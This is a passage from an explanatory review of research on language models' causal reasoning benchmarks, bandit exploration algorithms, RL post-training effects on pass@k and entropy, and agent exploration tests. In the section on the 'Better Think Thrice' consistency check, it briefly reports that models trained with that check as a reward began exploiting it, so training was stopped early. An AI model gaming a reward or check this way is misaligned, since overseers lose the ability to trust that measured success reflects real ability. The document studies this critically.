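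A more general problem is that a question can ask about an intervention without requiring any causal reasoning. For example, if nothing confounds fertiliser and ripening, the raw comparison gives the right answer. When Dai and colleagues generated intervention and counterfactual questions at random, 57.9% could be solved by a simpler calculation from a lower level of the causal hierarchy. Qwen3-8B got 29.3% of these questions right and 17.1% of the rest. It was also more accurate on questions in mathematical notation (35.4%) than on those in prose (19.8%) or computer code (16.1%).

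Another way to prevent recall is to give the variables meaningless names. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses small simulated systems whose variables have four-letter nonsense names. For each question, the model gets all the rules and must work out what happens, or would have happened, if one variable were set to a new value. The systems have up to ten variables, so the model may have to follow the effects through a long chain. GPT-5.5 got 44.7% of these questions right. It got 60.9% on similar systems with medical names, but the two sets were built separately, so the medical systems may simply be easier.

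The scoring is strict because the model must predict every variable in the system correctly. A model that got each of ten variables right 92% of the time would get all ten right only 43% of the time. GPT-5.5 could not have recalled the behaviour of systems with made-up names, so its successes are evidence against the view that language models only recite. Its failures are mistakes in applying rules given in the question.

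### Questions about a passage of text

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reasoning about ordinary prose. It has 4,145 passages, each with one multiple-choice question at each of three levels. In one passage, a blocked artery in a patient's heart goes untreated for four hours while heart muscle dies. The questions ask what cut off the blood supply, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether less muscle would have died if somebody had found the blockage at the first screening.

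To limit recall, Li and colleagues used only pairs of events that three strong models had judged causally unrelated without the passage. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| | Find the stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
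| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The first column, which the benchmark calls causal discovery, is closer to a test of reading comprehension, because the passage contains the answer. This may be why a small model does nearly as well on it as a large one. The drop in the other columns is harder to dismiss, since people lost only three to five points on the same questions. Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals to 77.5%, still well below the human score. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

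About half of the wrong counterfactual answers from a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, were statements that the passage did not support. For example, an option might claim that reopening the artery halves the death rate, when the passage gives no such figure. Such an answer counts as wrong even if it is true. The test therefore partly measures whether a model sticks to the text, which matters for a doctor's report but differs from understanding causes. When the researchers marked the relevant sentences for the models, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

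### Open-ended what-ifs

Many real causal questions have no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 of these, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Six models wrote free-form answers. GPT-5.4 then broke each answer into a graph of causal links, checked whether the text clearly supported each link, and separately graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score is the average of the link score and the requirements score.

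GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 52.0. The most common fault in weak answers was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. Answers also departed from the premise, for example by including smartphones when the premise ruled them out.

The check on links tests whether an answer states them clearly, and a clearly stated link can be false, so a score of 64.6 does not mean that 64.6% of the answers were correct. The grader's errors also lower the scores. People who inspected its graphs judged 8 to 11% of the links invalid, so even an excellent answer could lose points. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, though its final scores correlated well with human ratings, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. The results are reasonable evidence that long causal explanations contain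 gaps, but because no human answers were scored for comparison, they are weak evidence about how far the models are from human performance.

### Training on simulated causes

Counterfactual outcomes can't be observed in the real world, so there is little natural data for learning counterfactual reasoning. A simulated system can supply this data because its rules are known and a program can compute the right answer to any question about it.

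Dai and colleagues generated about 67,000 training questions this way, covering 18 types of causal question in mathematical notation, code and prose. They then trained three small models on correct solutions written by larger ones. On new questions of the same types, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 24.2% to 51.2%, ahead of Qwen3-32B (34.9%) and GPT-5.4-mini (46.1%).

They also tested the models on seven benchmarks made by other people. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B and compares the new training data with an earlier set derived from CLadder.

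| Benchmark | Before training | New data | Data derived from CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 71.2 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Corr2Cause | 32.3 | 47.7 | 31.8 |
| Counterfactuals in code and prose (ExecCF) | 59.3 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| Everyday causal questions (BBEH) | 46.0 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| Average of all seven | 58.4 | 68.1 | 53.6 |

Training on questions from one benchmark improved the model's score on that benchmark but made it worse at most of the others. Training on the varied data improved scores on all of them, including Corr2Cause, which asks models to infer causes from correlations and was not among the 18 types. These gains were smaller than those on questions like the ones in the training data, and one of the three models got slightly worse on a second test of everyday reasoning.

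Astorga and colleagues also built their nonsense systems to train models. With this training, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, improved from 14.7% to 39.2% on new nonsense systems, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On medical systems, which it had not trained on, it gained about half as much, from 18.3% to 31.1%, and remained far behind GPT-5.5. It also improved on word problems and causal networks from other sources. A somewhat larger model learnt about as much from simulators it had written itself as from GPT-5's, so the method does not need a stronger model to supply the data.

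The largest model trained in either study has 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a frontier model would gain as much. A frontier model may already have learnt much of this elsewhere.

### Checking an answer against its reversal

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each. The model first calculates the takings, 36 euros, and then what they would have been with 10 loaves. It then changes the number back to 12 and recalculates. If the first and last answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the model tries again until they agree, which took about four attempts on average.

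The method raised accuracy on altered arithmetic and programming problems for several small open-weight models, the largest of which was Phi-4. The problems were similar to those used to develop the check, so there is little evidence that it helps on other kinds of problems.

Agreement is also easier to achieve than correct reasoning. A model that ignored both changes and answered 36 three times would pass, because the check doesn't examine the middle answer. The model also has access to its first answer while writing the last, and could copy it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the check serves as a reward in training, and had to stop training early to keep models from exploiting it. Running the three steps separately would prevent copying but require more computing, and a model that ignored the changes would still pass.

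### Letting the model run code

A language model that can write and run code doesn't have to do long calculations in text. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 such models in July 2026. Each task provides a newly generated story describing what affects what, and a table of data that may contain noisy measurements. The model writes code to analyse the data, then either answers a causal question or states that the data cannot answer it.

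In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil type, which nobody has measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, so it is a hidden confounder. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. With extra assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field, the instrument can be used to find the size of that effect. The causal graph alone does not justify those assumptions.

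Every model could extract the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in how well they judged whether the graph and data were enough to answer the question. The most common reasoning error was to claim that they were enough when they weren't, usually because of an instrumental variable. An economist willing to add the necessary assumptions might make the same claim, but the task is to determine what follows from the graph.

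The table shows how often some of the models got these and other yes-or-no decisions right, averaged over three runs. The realistic exam imitates the mix of problems in published data sets, and the hard exam concentrates on difficult judgements and noisy data.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
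| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1's odd pattern is partly due to its safety filters, which blocked some of the realistic tasks. For the hard exam, the researchers left out stories that had triggered a refusal. The realistic exam also has only about 34 of these decisions, so each is worth about three points.

GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence against the parrot thesis in its original form. The stories and data were new, and scores stayed stable when the researchers changed the story and variable names but kept the underlying system. However, the story states the causal graph, so a high score does not show that a model could have found the graph from the data.

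Leban and colleagues did not test the same models without code, so their study cannot show how much running code helps. When models could run code, programming and software errors were the rarest cause of failure. The models often gave good numerical estimates but were too confident in them. Ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so less often, and three quarters of the misses were centred in the right place but too narrow. The tables were fixed, so a model that correctly found a question unanswerable could not run an experiment to answer it.

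## Why is systematic exploration hard to learn?

An agent that can run experiments still has to decide which ones are worth running. In the room with the lamp, two trials were enough because each immediately gave a conclusive result. More often, the results are noisy and the agent gives up some reward to run a trial. In a long task, it may see no result until the end.

### Two slot machines

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round, an agent pulls one of several arms and sees only the reward from that arm. Suppose arm A pays one coin with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities.

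A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average. The chance that A pays on its first try and B doesn't is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B's average is then zero, and A's average can never fall to zero because A has paid once. The learner never tries B again and loses 0.1 coins a round on average, or 100,000 coins over a million rounds. More rounds don't correct its estimate of B because they only provide evidence about A. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that greedy learners fail with substantial probability even if they start with many samples of each arm. According to *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), greedy play can do well when there are very many arms because it then explores as a side effect.

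One fix is to pull a random arm in, say, 10% of rounds. The learner then finds out that B is better, but half of its random pulls still go to A, so it loses about 5,000 coins over a million rounds. It can also explore less over time. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that with a well-chosen schedule, regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^(2/3). But a fixed schedule doesn't depend on the results so far, so the learner keeps testing a clearly bad arm as often as one that may be good.

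A better rule is to be optimistic about whatever one knows little about. The UCB1 algorithm (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound") always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

where μ̄(a) is the arm's average reward so far, n(a) is how often the agent has pulled it, and t is the total number of pulls. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and slowly grows when it pulls others. The table follows the unlucky opening, in a run where A then fails once and pays once.

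| Pulls so far | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 + 1.18 = 2.18 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | A (fails) |
| 3 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A (pays) |
| 4 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | B |

Even if A had paid every time, the rule would have gone back to B on the seventh pull.

Unless the samples are very misleading, UCB1 pulls the worse arm only while the gap between the arms, Δ, is at most twice that arm's bonus. Solving for n gives at most 8 ln T/Δ² pulls, each of which loses Δ on average, so regret is at most about 8 ln T/Δ. For arms A and B, this bound is about 1,105 coins over a million rounds, and only 184 more over ten million. The loss never quite stops, because a neglected arm's bonus eventually grows large enough that UCB1 tries it again, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains.

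Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses chance instead. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm's payout rate, draws one value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If it starts by treating all rates as equally likely, it has a one-in-six chance of pulling B next after the unlucky opening. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that Thompson sampling's regret also grows only logarithmically.

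The problem is largely solved for bandits. But UCB1 counts how often it has tried each option. An agent that sees through a camera or writes text rarely encounters exactly the same situation twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong choice, and gives a reward only if all 20 choices are right. Random play succeeds about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or roughly once in a million. With 30 steps, it would succeed about once in a billion. Until the first success, every policy the agent tries earns zero reward, so the agent can't use rewards to tell which policy is better.

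How much systematic exploration helps depends on what the agent can observe during an episode. If it observes nothing until the episode ends, it can only avoid repeating a sequence, which halves the average number of episodes needed to about 524,000. If a wrong choice ends the episode at once, an agent that remembers its mistakes needs at most 21 episodes.

### How Montezuma's Revenge was solved

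For several years the standard test of this problem was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid. The player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a rolling skull to reach the first key, and earns no points until then. The 2015 network that made deep reinforcement learning famous by playing dozens of Atari games scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

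Novelty bonuses made the first big difference. They reward the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has seen, which replaces the counts in UCB1 with something a network can estimate. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two networks for this. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second, g, trains on the screens the agent visits to predict the first one's output. The bonus for a screen s is the prediction error:

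$$\text{bonus}(s) = \lVert g(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The error is small on familiar screens because g has been trained on them. It is large in a new room, so the agent receives a reward for getting there. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, above the usual human benchmark of about 4,750, and sometimes finished the first level.

This took about two billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed. It also worked because novelty accompanies progress in this game. A new room usually means the player has got further, and dying leads back to familiar screens. An agent on the web could keep opening unfamiliar pages forever without making progress.

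Novelty bonuses also fade. If an agent sees two new corridors and explores the first, the bonus near the entrance to the second may be gone by then, leaving the agent no reason to go back. Even if it tries, its random exploratory actions may kill it on the way. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed *Go-Explore* to avoid both problems by remembering promising places and returning directly to them.

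1. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny grey picture, so that screens that look nearly alike count as one place.
2. For every place it has reached, it stores the state of the game and the actions that led there.
3. It picks a stored place, preferring those it has rarely visited, and restores the game to that point.
4. It takes random actions from there and stores any new places. It also replaces an old record if it has found a better way to the same place.
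5. After many rounds of this, it trains a network to reproduce the best sequence of actions while random disturbances interfere, starting near the end of the sequence and working backwards.

In the 20-step task, if each right choice led to a place that looked new, restoring the furthest place reached before each attempt would reduce the average from a million episodes to about 40 attempts. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points without special knowledge of the game, and over 650,000 when it was given some, such as the player's position and number of keys.

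The method depends on restoring an earlier state exactly, which is possible in an emulator but not in a warehouse or on a live website. A later version instead trained the agent to return to the stored state, which still requires the route to work a second time. Both versions also need a quick way to tell which situations count as the same place. A tiny greyscale image of the screen works well for an old video game, but it is hard to say what would work for a software project.

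### Answers a language model never samples

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes those that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that only the final answer earns a reward, while one early mistake can spoil everything after it. This resembles the 20-step task, except that the model starts from what it learnt from text rather than from random play.

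If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success among k samples is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For p of one in a million and k = 64, this is 0.000064, so about one group in 15,600 contains a right answer. All the others contribute nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. GRPO gives answer i the weight

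$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (A tiny constant added to σ_r prevents division by zero.) If one of eight answers is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight fail, every weight is zero. The hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, therefore often teach it nothing. A group without successes may also mean that the checker is wrong. In building tasks for *K2-Horizon* (2026), the leading cause of false zero scores was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checker.

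In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing one exact movie quote about life and a box of chocolates.

| Model | Produced the quote before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
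| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of these models, so the failure wasn't due to size. After Clay and colleagues trained it on examples until it produced the quote 43% of the time, reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%.

They also trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single contest problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 10.2%, while adding rewards for five intermediate steps of the known solution raised it to 92.2%. This shows that the model was held back by a lack of feedback rather than a lack of ability. But we can't conclude that such training can teach something wholly new, because the model could already solve the problem occasionally, and rewarding the steps required knowing the solution.

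### New abilities or more frequent ones?

In Go, reinforcement learning discovered strategies that nobody had taught it. A program playing against itself wins about half its games, so it never runs out of feedback. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also discovers new strategies in language models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that it doesn't.

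Researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for larger k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to 0% on the second, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@64 falls to 50%.

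Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models, which had no reinforcement learning, overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the contest problems that the trained model could. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised pass@k across the range of k.

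One objection is that a model given enough tries will guess some answers correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For five of six such AIME problems (they left out one unclear case), at least one right answer came with correct reasoning. Programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

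*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same view with 29 school arithmetic problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

Agents were a natural place to look for an exception, since using tools over many steps is less common in web text than mathematics is. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three agent benchmarks, giving each up to 128 tries per task. One benchmark, WebShop, asks an agent to find and buy a particular product in a simulated shop. These are the results there for Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google:

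| Share of tasks | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The base model overtook the finished one after about three tries, but the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its finished version after 128. Across all models and benchmarks, the finished models gained less from extra tries than the base models did in 36 of 42 cases.

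The comparison has weaknesses. Oh and colleagues turned off the finished models' extended reasoning, which is part of what training had taught them. The finished models ran in the standard harness, while the base models ran in a specially made one that made the finished models perform worse. The companies do not fully disclose their training recipes, so the loss may come partly from other stages of training. The loss matters only to some users. Someone who needs a single reliable purchase is better off with the finished model, while someone searching for a proof that a computer can check may want the variety.

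### Why variety disappears

Researchers measure variety by entropy, which for one choice among possible next words j is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

This is zero if the model always picks the same word, and 2.3 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten. Entropy often falls steeply during reinforcement learning, sometimes almost to zero, so the model keeps sampling much the same answers and stops finding others. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs, in which R is performance and a and b are constants:

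$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance rises as entropy falls. If the formula holds until entropy reaches zero, performance peaks at b − a.

Variety falls even when several methods are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its answers, by drawing a diagram in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. Training reinforces only what the model samples, so algebra gets six times as much reinforcement as the diagram and its lead grows. Like the greedy learner in the bandit problem, the model comes to favour what was rewarded first. This is consistent with *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which traces the loss of variety mainly to the words in better-than-average answers.

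Adding randomness after training doesn't undo the loss. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, so that its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems than before when given many tries, but still fewer than the base model. Too much entropy during training is also harmful because, according to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), noise then swamps the reward signal.

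### Tasks the base model could not do

Yue and colleagues' results come from models trained in the usual way on familiar kinds of problems. In the same year, Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* that much longer training let models solve some puzzles on which the base model did poorly.

For a cleaner test, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in training. Qwen3-4B had to write programs that recognise particular colour patterns, and solved none of the test problems in 128 tries. Training with a reward only for fully correct programs failed, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when under 1% of programs were fully correct. Those few correct programs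 were enough for them to switch back to the all-or-nothing reward. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on rules for shortening strings of letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. Some test problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit, so the network had to invent shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" directly. On the two hardest levels, the starting network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After training with a reward only for the right final letter, it solved some of them within 16 tries.

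Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could check every shortcut. A network that imitated its own successful answers also invented shortcuts, but many were invalid, since an answer can be correct despite containing a bad step. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are common in failures. If the starting network's first training data rarely showed several shortening steps in a row, the network never learnt to use shortcuts reliably, even when single steps were common enough.

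The experiment was repeated with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 tries. Before training, the model rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. The trained model also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a shortcut that its training had never required.

These experiments refute the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a language model beyond what it could practically do before. Zero successes in 1,024 tries does not prove that the probability was zero, so training may have amplified something that happened once in 100,000 tries, but by that standard nearly any skill already exists in the base model. The experiments do support the weaker claim that the standard recipe often fails to extend what a model can do, because in Sun and colleagues' test the all-or-nothing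 reward failed until the model had first been trained with partial credit.

However, the new skills generalized only partly. Sun and colleagues' models could handle somewhat harder versions of their training problems and some new combinations, but did badly on problems that needed a different idea. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

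Studies disagree on when reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions, f and g, separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to compute f(g(x)). But *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no improvement on chains of three to five problems unless earlier training had included chains of two. Qu's own experiments on three small models suggest why. A model can master every part and still learn nothing if it never samples a complete solution, but a modest number of worked combinations can be enough to get it started. Once a model can combine two problems, training on pairs also helps with longer chains. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on pairs of problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains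 of three to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on single problems.

### Exploration methods in 2026

A model can learn to reach answers it never samples if it is shown a few of them. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 tries per problem to find the limit of what it could solve, picked 20 problems near that limit, and trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them before continuing with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This method extends what the model can do, but the new ideas come from the teacher rather than from exploration.

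A program can reward intermediate steps without a teacher by estimating how promising each step is, for instance by completing the solution many times from that point. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, found that the gains didn't justify the extra computation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method was ahead of plain GRPO after the same number of training updates, but 14.3 points behind after generating the same amount of text. None of the four versions they tried beat plain GRPO with equal training time. Sun and colleagues' partial credit needed much less computation because the tests for each program already existed.

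Other methods change what the model samples. Oh and colleagues make sampling more random on problems that are hard for the model and less random on easy ones. In two agent environments, this improved results both on the first try and over many tries. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that when every answer in the first group is wrong, trying a different strategy finds substantially more correct answers than continuing as before with the same amount of extra sampling. This is closer to systematic exploration than added randomness is, because it uses the failures to decide what to try next.

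*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines two ideas similar to those that worked on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It gives a bonus for correct answers that differ from one another, and it restarts from promising points in the middle of an answer. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks by about five points on the first try and seven points within 16 tries. Restarting is easy here because an unfinished answer is only text, which a program can restore exactly. An agent working outside a simulator often can't undo its actions, such as sending an email.

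## How well do language-model agents explore?

A trained language model working as an agent also has to explore, usually with a limited number of tries. Suppose it is allowed to run a slow test suite twenty times to find out why a program crashes. After two runs it concludes that the database is the cause, and it uses the other eighteen to test changes to the database settings. If the fault is in the network code, those eighteen runs are wasted, and the agent would probably waste twenty more on the database too. Agents that search for documents or choose laboratory experiments face the same risk. Training is usually over by this stage, so the agent can learn about its new environment only from the record of actions and results in its prompt.

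### Bandits, from GPT-4 to newer models

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandits described in words. In the main version, a model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%.

Over so few rounds, luck affects the total reward too much to separate good learners from bad ones. The researchers therefore counted suffix failures, runs where the model never presses the best button after some point, such as halfway. A greedy learner fails this way after bad luck with the best button. They also checked for the opposite failure, pressing all the buttons about equally often until the end. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs, even over 500 rounds.

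Only one of the tested setups explored well. Its prompt included a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, and GPT-4 reasoned in writing before each choice. A program also supplied a summary of how often GPT-4 had pressed each button and the button's average reward. GPT-4's reward was comparable to that of Thompson sampling. Without the summary, the same setup failed. Like the counts in UCB1, such averages are of little use when an agent rarely faces the same choice twice.

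With similar summaries and a chance to reason first, some newer models also manage simple bandits, although the names of the options can mislead them. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models in August 2026 on bandits with three options, measuring regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a regret of 0.15, the same as the UCB1 algorithm. When the task was to recommend clothes and the names suggested the wrong item, its regret rose to 0.56. In the same task, OLMo-3.1-32B had a regret of 1.00 when the worst option was called "Highest".

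These runs had no noise, so trying each option once would have been enough to find the best one. Good names are useful evidence in ordinary life, and accurate ones did lower regret here, but OLMo failed to test whether the names were accurate. Models also explored much more after a negative reward than after a positive one, as if any positive reward were good enough. The study ran each condition only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

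Sticking to one option does little harm if the options' payoffs differ clearly. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (March 2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek rarely switched buttons after a loss. When one button gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, they still chose the better one in at least 95% of rounds at the strictest settings.

An agent can also explore too haphazardly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from drawing conclusions. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the 90% button. Some buttons are blocked in each round. A red result multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the 90% button by 1.8, and a green result divides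 them by five. The best policy is to press, in each round, the available button that seems most likely to be the 90% button.

This policy succeeds 68% of the time. People succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 points but losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses worse than people did, and nearly all of these differences were statistically significant. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

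### Three tasks with early traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) presents three tasks where a mediocre solution is easy to find and a much better one requires a wider search. The model is told how many queries it has. Its score is the best value it finds, divided by the best possible value.

- In the hill task, the model picks numbers between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at each. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high.
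- In the tree task, the model moves outwards from the root of a tree with 772 nodes, and each query reveals the value of one node. Three of the root's branches are traps, where values start high but then hardly improve. Three others start low and rise steadily to the best values.
- In the true-or-false task, the model sets 15 variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which needs particular values for four variables. Until all four are right, changing any of them leaves the count the same.

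The researchers compared the models with baseline programs of a few lines each. On the hill task, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the highest point found. On the tree task, it picks the next node at random, favouring those next to high values. On the true-or-false task, it uses half its queries on random settings, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting so far. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so the chance that at least one of 24 random settings meets it is 79%.

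These are average scores with 48 queries:

| Model | Reasoning | Hill | Tree | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | minimal | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | medium | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano | minimal | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | medium | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
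| Baseline program | none | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

On the tree task, GPT-5 scored 0.58 with 36 queries and 0.77 with 60, while the baseline scored 0.94 and 0.97. On the hill task, a run that finds only a low hill scores at most about 0.25. GPT-5 averaged 0.72, so it must have found the tall peak in many runs and missed it entirely in others.

Records of failed runs by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, show how this happens. On the hill task, it spread its first six queries over the range and made the other 42 near low hills. On the tree task, it followed one branch to the end, regardless of the values it found. On the true-or-false task, it changed only a few variables at a time, which rarely gets all four important ones right.

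Only three of the ten models ran in reasoning mode: the medium versions of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning capped at 2,048 tokens (short chunks of text). Reasoning lowered six of their nine scores in the table and raised three. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, so these results do not show how well it would explore at full reasoning effort. The same researchers designed the traps and the baselines, so the baselines suit the tasks well. However, spreading queries over a range before concentrating on one part of it doesn't require inside knowledge.

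### Why several short runs can beat one long run

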